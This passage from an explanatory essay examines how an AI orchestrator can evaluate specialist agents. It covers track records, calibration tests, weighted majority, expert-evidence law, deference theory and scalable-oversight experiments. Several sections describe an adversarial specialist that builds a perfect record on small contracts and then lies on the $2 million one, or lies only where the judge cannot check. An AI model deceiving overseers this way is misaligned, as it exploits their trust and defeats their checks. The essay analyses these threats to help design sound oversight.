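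But the result that becomes visible may not answer the novice's question. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a driver's brake pads. If the new pads work, the driver has evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but hardly any evidence that the old ones needed replacing.

The contract labels have the same defect. If the specialist wrongly labels a lease transferable, the landlord may object and reveal the mistake. But when it wrongly labels a lease not transferable, the business asks for and gets consent it did not need, and nobody finds out. A record the orchestrator compiles from complaints would therefore favour a specialist that labels too many leases not transferable. Paying the lawyer to read some contracts with each label would correct this.

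Short records are also unreliable. Suppose one specialist is right 95% of the time and another 90%, and the lawyer checks 20 labels from each. The worse specialist will do at least as well as the better one about 39% of the time. With 400 checked labels from each, the chance falls below 1%.

### How an ignorant forecaster can pass a test

If specialists give probabilities instead of labels, even a long record can mislead. The usual test is calibration. Of the contracts that a specialist gave a 70% chance of being transferable, about 70% should turn out to be transferable. But if 70% of all the contracts are transferable, a specialist can pass by saying "70%" every time without reading any of them.

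Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run without even knowing the overall share. Their method works on any sequence of outcomes, including one that an opponent chooses to defeat it. The method has to be partly random. If the opponent could predict each forecast, they could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, and the forecaster would never be calibrated. The opponent may know the method and every past forecast, but not the current random draw.

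In *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003), Alvaro Sandroni proved that no test of a fixed length avoids this problem if it meets one reasonable-sounding condition: a forecaster who knows the true probabilities must be very likely to pass, whatever those probabilities are.

The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. Suppose a true expert passes at least 95% of the time. Then a forecaster who knew how nature generates the outcomes could pass at least 95% of the time by announcing the true probabilities. The minimax theorem implies that the forecaster also has a single randomised strategy that passes at least 95% of the time whatever nature does. The forecaster can follow that strategy without knowing anything about the weather. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni, in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008), extended the result to tests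 with no fixed end, as long as the verdict on any date depends only on predictions up to that date.

These theorems assume that the tester knows nothing about how the outcomes arise, but an orchestrator often knows something. If it knows that a good lawyer can label most leases correctly, it can demand definite labels and require 95% accuracy. This test breaks Sandroni's condition, because even a true expert would fail it if the outcomes were coin tosses. But when leases do have answers, a guesser will reliably fail it, provided no label is so common that a specialist could pass by repeating it.

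Limits on computation can also stop an ignorant forecaster from passing a test, because the strategy that Sandroni proved exists may take far too long to compute. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2009), Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a fast test that such a forecaster could pass only by solving very hard computational problems. Suppose, for example, that a huge number always precedes its prime factors in the data. Someone who knows the source can predict the factors, but anyone else would have to work them out.

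A third option is to test two forecasters against each other. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) that a simple test can identify which of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, provided that one of them does. The test favours the forecaster who assigned a higher probability to the outcomes that occurred. Suppose that one specialist gives 90% to its preferred label on each of 20 contracts and is right on 18, while the other always says 50%. Each correct label multiplies the odds in favour of the first specialist by 0.9/0.5, and each wrong one by 0.1/0.5. After 20 contracts, the odds are about 1,570 to 1. If neither specialist knows the true probabilities, the test can only identify whose guesses fit the outcomes better.

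### Following whichever specialist has done best

An orchestrator with several specialists can weigh all their answers instead of picking one specialist in advance. Computer scientists call this prediction with expert advice. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth (1994) describes one of the best-known methods. Every specialist starts with a weight of 1. The orchestrator adopts the label with more total weight behind it, learns the right answer, and then halves the weight of every specialist that was wrong.

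Here is the method with three specialists and five contracts:

| Contract | Weights of A, B and C | Who is right | Weight for right and wrong label | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | A | 1 and 2 | wrong |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | A and B | 1.5 and 0.5 | right |
| 3 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | A | 1 and 0.75 | right |
| 4 | 1, 0.25, 0.125 | B and C | 0.375 and 1 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | A | 0.5 and 0.375 | right |

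The orchestrator makes two mistakes. A makes one, and a simple majority vote would have made three.

The method comes with a guarantee. Whenever the orchestrator is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong label, and halving that part leaves at most three quarters of the total. With N specialists, the total after M mistakes is therefore at most N × (3/4)^M. If the best specialist has made m mistakes, its own weight is (1/2)^m, which cannot exceed the total. Rearranging gives:

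M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ N)

If the best of eight specialists gets 20 of 400 contracts wrong, the orchestrator gets at most 55 wrong, even if the other seven work together to mislead it. Another version picks a specialist at random in proportion to its weight and reduces the weights more slowly. It makes at most about 40 mistakes on average over the same 400 contracts, and its error rate gets closer to the best specialist's as the number of contracts grows.

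The guarantee is only relative, so eight bad specialists would still produce bad results. It also assumes that the orchestrator learns the right answer every time. For the contracts, that would mean paying the lawyer $200,000 to read all 400, which would make the specialists unnecessary. In practice, the orchestrator would update the weights using only the contracts the lawyer reads.

### The specialist that is wrong once

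The forecasting tests and the weighted majority do not protect against a specialist that is accurate until the one case that matters. The theorems about tests concern forecasters who pretend to know more than they do. But an adversarial specialist may really be an expert, so it can pass any fair test honestly until it chooses to lie. A comparative test would rank it above an honest rival.

The weighted majority can make things worse. Suppose the $2 million contract comes last and the adversary has labelled the other 399 correctly. The adversary still has a weight of 1, while an honest specialist with 20 mistakes has a weight of about one millionth, so seven such specialists together could not outvote it. The adversary's single error costs $2 million, while an honest specialist's errors would cost about $180,000 on average.

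Scoring the specialists in dollars doesn't make the guarantee useful, because the gap it allows scales with the largest possible loss. Even the gentler version would only ensure that the orchestrator lost at most about $41 million more than the best specialist, while getting every contract wrong would cost $3.6 million.

A specialist's record on low-value contracts is weak evidence of how it will handle a high-value one if it can tell them apart. The orchestrator could hide the value of each contract, though the text of a large lease may reveal it. If the orchestrator can't hide the value, it has to spend $500 on the lawyer for the high-value contract, regardless of the specialist's record.

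### When everyone follows the same records

Track records can also mislead when nobody is lying. Huang, in *Track Records*, simulated a community of agents who try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. There are six possible answers. Each agent tosses the coin once per round and updates its beliefs, with more or less random error depending on the agent. It then mixes in the average opinion of the agents with the best records, and agents differ in how much weight they give to this advice and how many others they consult. The records are perfect and public. Each one is the agent's average score for predicting tosses, where a single prediction scores:

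1 − (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so a forecast of 30% heads scores 0.51 if the coin lands heads and 0.91 if it lands tails.

Over 600 runs of 100 rounds each, agents who took advice from the top performers ended up less accurate on average than agents who worked alone. The most-consulted agents were also much less likely to have the most accurate beliefs. Huang explains that some agents do well early by luck, and the rest move towards their opinions. Once everyone believes nearly the same thing, the good agents can no longer be told apart from the lucky ones by their records.

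The best remedy was to have agents wait 50 rounds before taking advice. Their accuracy improved greatly once they began taking it. When half of the agents chose their advisers at random, accuracy rose only modestly, because these agents sometimes listened to bad advice.

Huang contrasts this with models in which complete novices follow the best performers, as in the weighted majority. An orchestrator that scores its specialists privately and never shows them each other's answers is closer to those models, so it should mostly avoid the trap. The risk is greater on a marketplace with public ratings, where specialists can consult the current leader or train on its output. By Goldman's argument, their later agreement with the leader would then be very little evidence that it is right, and the ratings would keep reinforcing the lead of whichever specialist was lucky first.

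### How courts screen expert evidence

Courts have long had to decide which experts a group of non-experts may hear. From 1923, as Goldman recounts, US federal judges asked whether an expert's method had won general acceptance in its field. In 1993 the Supreme Court made this one of several criteria, along with peer review. Under the current Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side that offers an expert must show the judge that the testimony:

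- will help the jury or judge who decides the facts
- rests on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- applies those methods reliably to the case

A 2023 amendment to the rule states that the side offering the expert must show that this is more likely than not. Many courts had been admitting doubtful testimony and letting the jury decide how much weight to give it, according to a report by the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026).

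Under Rule 702, a judge assesses the expert's material and method and need not decide whether the conclusion is true. An orchestrator could likewise ask a legal specialist which documents it read, what test it applied for consent to a transfer, and how each clause met that test. The burden of proof matters as much as the questions. A judge who remains unsure keeps the testimony out, whereas the orchestrators in TrustFork tended to carry on. Levy's objection still applies in part, since judging whether a method is reliable can take expertise.

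Rule 702 applies when an expert witness relies on an AI tool, but it does not clearly apply when the witness is not an expert, such as an operator who ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. The committee's proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four requirements to AI output presented without an expert witness. The committee published a draft for comment in August 2025, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad.

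In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now and to study a new version. The new version covers only artificial intelligence and would require the side offering the evidence to give its opponent reasonable notice. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Some commenters had wanted to require an expert every time, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough.

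Even if the rule survives, it will not take effect soon. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the earliest effective date was more than three years away. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that the committee had scheduled a small conference with technical experts for October 15. Law360's undated *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

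The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin instead proposes treating AI output as hearsay, in a forthcoming article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Witnesses generally cannot repeat in court what another person told them, but no rule now squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Bellin would extend the hearsay rule to AI and use its existing exceptions to decide what to admit. The committee had doubted that hearsay law would fit, because its remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This is only partly true of a language model, because an orchestrator can ask a specialist as many questions as it likes, although the specialist faces no penalty for lying.

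## Should the specialist's view replace the generalist's own or be averaged with it?

An orchestrator that has found a trustworthy specialist can still disagree with it. Suppose the orchestrator reads a lease and concludes that the landlord can block a transfer, but the legal specialist labels the lease transferable. The orchestrator could drop its own reading, settle on a view between the two, or treat both readings as evidence and work out what they jointly support. Philosophers call the first option preemption, and they have mostly debated it assuming that the expert is honest. The answer changes if the expert may be dishonest.

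### The argument for dropping one's own view

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described preemption as a feature of political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief in 2012. On Zagzebski's account, an authority's belief gives a person a reason to believe the same thing, and that reason "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing" it. Similarly, a driver who accepts the law's authority may know she is in a hurry but gives that no weight when she stops at a red light.

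Raz's main argument is that a person can match an authority's track record only by following the authority every time. Someone who first forms their own opinion and then gives the authority's some extra weight will make mistakes as rarely as the authority only in cases where the authority's opinion prevails. In the remaining cases, they will be wrong as often as before.

In the contract example, the specialist is right 95% of the time and the orchestrator 70%. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 128 of the 400 contracts, and the specialist will be right on 114 of those. An orchestrator that used its own label in a random fifth of the disagreements would cut the number of correct labels from 380 to about 360. The teams Pappu and colleagues studied compromised with their expert and lost accuracy in a similar way.

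Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest. People tend to guess green 75% of the time, which makes them right on 62.5% of flashes. Rats always pick green and are right on 75%. But Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, points out that always following the better source does not require discarding one's own reasons. A person could keep them, give the expert's view enough weight to settle every case, and be right just as often.

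### Replacing, averaging and combining

The orchestrator's own reasons start to matter when it needs a probability as well as a label. The table shows how confident it would be in the specialist's label under three methods, assuming that it and the specialist make independent mistakes and that each label is equally likely beforehand. The averaging method gives the specialist 90% of the weight.

| Method | Own reading agrees | Own reading disagrees |
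|---|---|---|
| Replace own view | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Average the two | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| Combine with Bayes' rule | 97.8% | 89.1% |

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, gives the correct figures. The orchestrator and the specialist agree on 272 contracts and are both right on 266 of them (97.8%). Averaging does badly here because an average always falls between the two opinions, so it makes the orchestrator less confident after a second, independent reading has supported the specialist. Replacement picks the right label every time that Bayes' rule does, but it hides the fact that 14 of the specialist's 20 errors fall among the 128 disagreements.

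Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, reports the philosopher Katherine Dormandy's argument that a person's own reason and an authority's opinion can together support a belief better than the authority's opinion alone. Dormandy holds that this is so when the two are consistent, are logically independent and do not make each other less likely.

These conditions seem too weak. An orchestrator that agreed with the specialist 72% of the time, whether the specialist was right or wrong, would meet them and be right about 70% of the time on its own. But its agreement would be no evidence that the specialist was right, like that of Goldman's non-discriminating reflector. A developer can test whether the orchestrator's reading helps by checking, on contracts the lawyer has already settled, whether the orchestrator agrees with the specialist more often when the specialist is right than when the specialist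 is wrong.

Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, in effect defend preemption by arguing that a layperson's own reading of the evidence typically adds nothing. Learning what an authority believes usually gives laypeople a reason to think that the authority has evaluated the evidence they hold better than they have. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, compares this with seeing widgets that look red and then learning that a red light is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their appearance no longer counts as evidence that they are.

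Arnon Keren defends preemption, the position that the specialist's view should replace the listener's own, by appealing to the nature of trust. He argues that trusting a speaker means lowering one's guard, and that a listener who keeps weighing their own reasons hasn't done so. Jäger replies that this leaves open whether such trust is rational, and that people can lower their guard partway. An orchestrator has to decide whether it is rational to trust each specialist in this way, so Keren's argument gives it little help.

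### Evidence the specialist has not seen

The argument from better evaluation works only if the specialist has considered what the orchestrator knows. Grundmann thinks experts have typically considered all the relevant evidence available to a layperson. This is much less likely for an AI specialist that never sees the orchestrator's conversation with the user. If the user mentioned in that conversation that the landlord had consented by email, the specialist's label doesn't account for it.

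Human experts can miss such evidence too. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should cross a point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to take another route at 5,500 feet, and set off without explaining. Bocheński followed, although the instructor may never have considered his reasons. An orchestrator is in a better position because it can forward the email and ask the specialist to reconsider.

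### Mistakes a novice can see

The track record argument also fails if the orchestrator can spot some of the specialist's mistakes. Lackey suggests following an authority except when one is certain that it is wrong. Suppose the specialist labelled the wrong file in four of its 20 mistakes, and the orchestrator notices. Correcting them raises the number of correct labels from 380 to 384. But if the orchestrator also "corrects" five labels that were right, the number falls to 379, one fewer than if it had left all the labels alone.

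Overruling therefore helps only if the specialist is wrong on more than half of the labels overruled. Disagreement alone doesn't justify overruling, since the specialist is right in 89% of disagreements. If the orchestrator's mistakes are independent of the specialist's, it should overrule a label only on contracts where its own reading is more than 95% reliable.

A defender of preemption can say that the specialist was never an authority on such points. Constantin and Grundmann say this about an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible when a layperson looks up on a clear night and cannot see it. Jäger objects that, oddly, the astronomer would then also lose authority when the layperson does see the comet. The dispute is partly about the word "authority", because both sides let the layperson look. A developer could list the points that the orchestrator checks at least as well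 as the specialist, such as file names, dates and sums, and have it rely on its own view on those points.

Sometimes the only sign of a mistake is that the answer sounds absurd. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. She says a patient may reject the advice because the patient is more confident that the dose is too high than that the doctor is a good guide. Lackey replies that comparing the two beliefs is a form of weighing, which preemption was supposed to rule out. She adds that if the doctor's word excluded everything the patient knew about pills, nothing would make the advice seem absurd.

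Grundmann answers with a narrower version, in which an expert's judgement excludes only reasons from the expert's own field. A layperson may still reject a judgement that contradicts itself, conflicts with another field or is disputed by other experts. Grundmann accepts that laypeople will then have to believe some things that sound false, but points out that such things are often true. For example, if someone added 12 metres to a rope that fitted tightly around the equator, it could sit about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, though most people guess almost zero. Similarly, a lease that plainly forbids transfer might be transferable because a statute overrides the clause. An orchestrator surprised by that claim should ask which statute applies before it overrules the specialist.

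### Experts as advisers

Lackey thinks people should always treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is evidence to weigh with everything else. Jurors treat expert witnesses this way, especially when each side brings its own. An adviser also has to explain her view and answer questions. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, but all she knows is that a colleague said so. The diagnosis is correct, but she cannot answer any questions about it. An orchestrator that passes on the label "transferable" without the reasoning cannot answer questions about it either.

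Lackey also hopes that laypeople can recognise a good adviser by clarity, patience and open-mindedness, but a language model can fake these as easily as it can fake a fluent rebuttal. Her more useful point here is that someone who has ignored all other evidence has nothing to fall back on when an authority loses its standing. Jäger adds that people often want understanding from an expert, and that they gain it by seeing where their own reasons went wrong, which they cannot do if they have set those reasons aside.

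An orchestrator can get most of the benefit of both views by acting on the specialist's label and recording its own reading separately. If the specialist later proves faulty, the orchestrator can use those readings to decide which labels to recheck first.

### What it means to defer to a probability

Formal work on deference replaces labels with probabilities. Write P(q) for the probability that the specialist gives to a claim q, and π(q) for the orchestrator's own. In the standard definition, one form of which comes from the logician Haim Gaifman (1988), the orchestrator defers to the specialist about q if, for every number t:

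π(q | P(q) = t) = t

The vertical bar means "given that". If the orchestrator learns only that the specialist gives q a probability of 80%, it gives q 80% too. If it also holds some evidence e that the specialist lacks, it should use the probability that the specialist would give after learning e:

π(q | e and P(q | e) = t) = t

How easily the orchestrator can combine its own evidence with a specialist's view depends on why the specialist knows more. The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes a database expert, who has more information, from an analyst expert, who is better at judging what information shows. A search agent that has read more files is a database expert. The orchestrator can add the landlord's email to that agent's findings itself, because it weighs evidence as well as the agent does. The legal specialist is mainly an analyst expert, because it understands the same lease better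 than the orchestrator does. It might notice that the landlord's email consents only to a sublease, so the orchestrator should give it the email to interpret.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that the standard definition of deference fails when experts are modest, that is, not certain that their own opinions are the ones to defer to. Suppose either an old law or a new one governs a lease, and the orchestrator thinks the two equally likely. If the old law applies, the specialist gives it a probability of 90%. If the new law applies, the specialist gives that one 80%. An orchestrator that knows this and hears "90% for the old law" can work out that the old law certainly applies, because the specialist would have given it only 20% if the new law applied. The definition requires the orchestrator to adopt the 90% figure, so an orchestrator that becomes certain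 does not count as deferring. Yet whichever law applies, the specialist's figures are closer to the truth than the orchestrator's original 50%.

Under an earlier repair, the orchestrator adopts the probability the specialist would have after learning that its own opinions are the expert ones. This solves the first problem but allows deference to a source that is always misleading. Suppose the specialist gives only 20% to whichever law applies, so that anyone who bet on the law it favoured would always lose. If the specialist learned that its opinions were the expert ones, it too could work out which law applies, so this case still satisfies the repaired definition.

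Dorst and colleagues propose that to defer to a source is to prefer, for any decision, to use its probabilities instead of one's own. Take a bet that pays $1 for naming the right law and costs $1 for naming the wrong one. The orchestrator's own guess breaks even on average, the 90%-or-80% specialist always wins, and the misleading one always loses. Dorst and colleagues prove that this preference is equivalent to the following condition, for every quantity X and number t:

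E_π(X | E_P(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

Here E_π is the orchestrator's estimate and E_P is the specialist's. If the orchestrator learns that the specialist's estimate is at least t, its own estimate must also be at least t. This condition weakens the standard definition by replacing "equal to" with "at least". If a wide enough range of accuracy measures counts as reasonable, the condition is equivalent to the orchestrator expecting the specialist's estimates to be more accurate than its own.

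The condition has to cover quantities as well as yes-or-no claims. In one of their examples with three possible outcomes, a person trusts an expert about the probability of every claim. A bet pays 29 in the first outcome and loses 3 or 13 in the others. The expert would accept this bet whatever its opinions were, but the person expects to lose 0.26 on it. Similarly, an orchestrator could trust a specialist on every label and still have reason not to let it decide how much money to risk.

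An expert can deserve this kind of deference even if its probabilities are somewhat wrong, although correcting them can be better still. Another of their examples can be applied to four contracts, two of them transferable. The specialist is certain and correct about one transferable contract and one non-transferable one. It gives each of the other two a 60% chance of being transferable, although only one is. Suppose a valid transfer gains $450 and an invalid one costs $550. An orchestrator that cannot tell the contracts apart would transfer none and gain nothing. If it used the specialist's probabilities, it would transfer three and gain $350. If it also knew that the 60% should be 50%, it would transfer only the one that is certain to be valid and gain $450.

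### What these accounts assume about honesty

These principles concern what the specialist believes, but the orchestrator receives only what the specialist reports, and an adversarial specialist can report a probability it doesn't hold. The principle about decisions also applies the specialist's probabilities to the orchestrator's gains and losses, but an adversarial specialist with the power to decide can pursue its own gains instead. An orchestrator may therefore have little reason to trust the specialist's reports, even if it would have good reason to adopt the specialist's actual beliefs.

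Bayes' rule can take account of this. Suppose there is a probability d that the specialist is adversarial and says "transferable" whatever the lease says. An honest specialist says it 95% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false. On hearing "transferable", the orchestrator should multiply its odds that the lease is transferable by:

[0.95 × (1 − d) + d] / [0.05 × (1 − d) + d]

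The table starts from even odds.

| Chance that the specialist is adversarial | Factor | Probability that the lease is transferable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 | 95.0% |
| 1% | 16.0 | 94.1% |
| 5% | 9.8 | 90.7% |
| 20% | 4 | 80.0% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 65.0% |
| 100% | 1 | 50.0% |

More expertise does little to offset suspicion. Even if an honest specialist never made mistakes, the factor could not exceed 1/d. If d, the chance of an adversary, is 5%, that limit is 20, barely above the factor of 19 for an ordinary honest specialist that nobody suspected.

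The label "not transferable" is still as strong evidence as it would be from a specialist known to be honest. This adversary never uses it, so hearing it multiplies the odds against transferability by 19, however likely the orchestrator thought an adversary was, unless it was certain of one. The orchestrator can rely on this only if it knows which way an adversary would lean. An adversary that always reversed the truth would be as useful as an honest expert to anyone who knew it did so. An adversary can avoid helping in this way by choosing its answers without regard to the truth, which makes them worthless as evidence.

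An adversary might also lie only about the $2 million contract. The same label from the same specialist would then warrant a factor of 19 on a small contract but, with a 5% chance of an adversary, only 9.8 on the large one. If the adversary labels every small contract correctly, 20 correct labels in a row raise the chance that the specialist is adversarial from 5% to about 13%, because an honest specialist would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. This increase disappears if honest specialists are as accurate as the adversary on small contracts.

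The orchestrator's own reading should also count for more when it suspects the specialist. Suppose it independently reads a lease as not transferable and the specialist says the opposite. The orchestrator's 70% accuracy multiplies the odds against transferability by 7/3. The specialist's label outweighs this as long as it multiplies the odds in favor by more than 7/3, which it does until the chance of an adversary reaches about 38%. Above that, the orchestrator should think its own reading more likely to be right, though whether to act on it also depends on the consequences of a mistake. It should read the lease before seeing the specialist's answer, since an adversary's explanation could influence how it reads the clauses.

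## Can a weaker judge catch the errors of one stronger specialist?

An orchestrator might notice a mistake in a specialist's label by reading the argument, asking questions and looking things up. Researchers have tested how well this works, mostly with people as judges and a language model as the specialist. An early experiment was encouraging. In later ones, judges rejected some of the model's wrong answers but even more of its correct ones, so they would have scored slightly higher by accepting every answer.

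### Assigned answers and chosen answers

To score a judge, researchers need questions that they can answer and the judge cannot. In sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, researchers pick a task on which the model knows more than the judges but less than human experts, and they use the experts' answers only to score the result. Researchers can also limit the judge's time to read a text, or use a small model to judge a large one.

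How well a judge scores by always deferring depends on who picks the answer that the specialist defends. In the original form of consultancy, researchers assign the answer and it is wrong half the time, so a judge who always defers scores only 50%. A method can beat this baseline and still be worse than trusting the specialist in ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that human judges in this set-up often err because the specialist obscures the relevant evidence. In open consultancy, the specialist picks the answer, so a judge who always defers scores as well as the specialist does.

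This makes open consultancy a fair test of an honest or faulty specialist, but not of an adversarial one.

Deference is hard to beat when the specialist is good. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the specialist is right with probability p. The judge wrongly rejects a share r of its correct answers and catches a share c of its wrong ones. The judge does better than deference only if:

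c > r × p / (1 − p)

If the specialist is right 75% of the time, a judge that rejects 10% of its correct answers must catch more than 30% of its wrong ones to reject more wrong answers than correct ones. The legal specialist is right 95% of the time, so it gives 19 correct answers for every wrong one. An orchestrator that rejected 4% of its correct labels would have to catch more than 76% of its mistakes.

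### An encouraging result from 2022

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early sandwiching experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People answered specialised exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, or had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story from the QuALITY benchmark. They could chat freely with an AI assistant.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
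|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants thought cross-examination had helped. They asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, asked whether each option was true or false in a separate question, and restarted the chat to see whether the model contradicted itself. An orchestrator could easily use the same techniques.

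The experiment was small, with four people per task. Bowman and colleagues had dropped a fifth person from each task because that person did so well alone that the model could add little. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which an orchestrator would not. Access to the model raised their average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. When the group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

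### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on the exam questions, longer conversations more often ended in wrong answers. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

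Harder questions may lead to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't show that cross-examination was useless. The pattern also didn't appear in the story questions, where nobody had time to learn the answers.

Still, by a rough calculation, this policy could account for the whole gain on the exam questions. Suppose that people either knew an answer or guessed among the four options. To score 57.2% alone, they must have known roughly 43% of the answers. The model, with a plain prompt, also scored 57.2%. If people deferred to it on the other 57% of questions, they would have scored about 76%, almost exactly their actual score. This assumes that the model was just as accurate on the questions people didn't know, which is probably generous.

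The policy scores well because the person and the model can correctly answer different questions. But on questions the person can't answer, it always accepts the model's answer, so it catches none of the model's errors there. The policy also becomes less useful as models improve, and once a model can correctly answer every question the person can, it gives the same results as always deferring.

An adversarial specialist could exploit this by lying only on questions the orchestrator can't answer, and the orchestrator's overall accuracy could still look excellent.

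### Judges with harder questions and more time

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that laypeople were unlikely to be able to answer. In a preliminary experiment, described in the extended 2025 version of their paper, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, whose initial answers were right on three of the four. Participants ended up 71% accurate, compared with 75% for the model alone. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was initially wrong, but their overall score implies that they ended up wrong in roughly 100 of the 576 cases where it was initially right.

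Even the 72 successes overstate how well people detected errors. In 20 of them, the model argued for the right answer during the chat. In 40, people drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. A model that was consistently wrong, or that lied competently, would contradict itself less.

The main experiment gave judges much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they:

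1. gave an initial probability for each option
2. read GPT-4's answer and argument, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"
3. revised their probabilities
4. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability

Half of them also received a list from GPT-4 of six questions to investigate when checking its answer. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

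| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always accept GPT-4's answer | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer, then research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and guidance, then research | 73% |
| Research with no AI help (10 people) | 73% |

The difference between the groups with and without guidance could easily be due to chance. In a second wave, people earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer, and the two groups still scored only 75% and 74%.

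The ten people without AI help were not randomly assigned, so their average is weak evidence about whether GPT-4's answer lowered the others' scores. But two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, so a careful non-expert could evidently find most of the answers online.

### Why research raised confidence in wrong answers

After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than when they had just read it, even if the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart. The guidance was meant to reduce the rise for wrong answers, but it reduced only the rise for right ones.

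Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Several participants took a lack of contrary evidence as support. One who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer". But finding no contrary evidence is strong support only if the search would probably have exposed a mistake. Suppose an answer is 75% likely to be right. If 20 minutes of research would contradict one in five wrong answers and no right ones, finding no contradiction should raise confidence only to 79%.

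A wrong answer can also contain many true details. If the specialist calls a lease transferable and quotes two clauses, the orchestrator can confirm that both clauses exist and still miss the annex that forbids the transfer. It would learn more by looking for what the lease would contain if it were not transferable. GPT-4's guidance was supposed to suggest such checks. But when experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, they thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

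Someone who weighed evidence correctly would, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers as they did more research. But the experiment had only 12 wrong answers, so it may by chance have included questions on which the easiest sources to find are misleading.

One possible remedy is for the orchestrator to research the question before seeing the specialist's answer. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others in which teams of people and AI did worse when the AI gave its answer first. The orchestrator could then send its disagreements with the specialist to a lawyer, though it would miss any mistake that it and the specialist had both made. Recchia and colleagues didn't test this idea.

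### How far these results reach

The main experiment used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. A current model would probably get more of the questions right, which would make it harder for a judge to do better than simply deferring. GPT-4 was also not instructed to mislead, so the experiment tested judges against a specialist that makes mistakes rather than one that deliberately deceives.

The judges were human. Recchia and colleagues tried to automate their work by training GPT-4o on the research records of the two most accurate participants. In another attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet split answers into separate facts and a program checked each one by web search. Neither method did better than simply asking a model the question. These models are old now too, and the researchers stress that their results cover only simple methods.

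The results fit a wider pattern. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's (2024) review of 106 experiments, in which a person and an AI working together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, but usually did better than either alone when the person was better.

Human judges would also be slow, taking 133 hours to check the 400 contracts at 20 minutes each. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports finding no literature on how to extend human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

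### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Instead of judging each answer, a weak overseer can help train the stronger model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small model label examples, then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. If the larger "student" ends up more accurate than its "teacher", the result is called weak-to-strong generalisation. Their measure of success is:

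performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the orchestrator labels contracts with 70% accuracy, and the student, a legal model, has a ceiling of 95%. If the student reaches 85% by training on the orchestrator's labels, it has recovered 15 points of the 25-point gap, or 0.6 of it.

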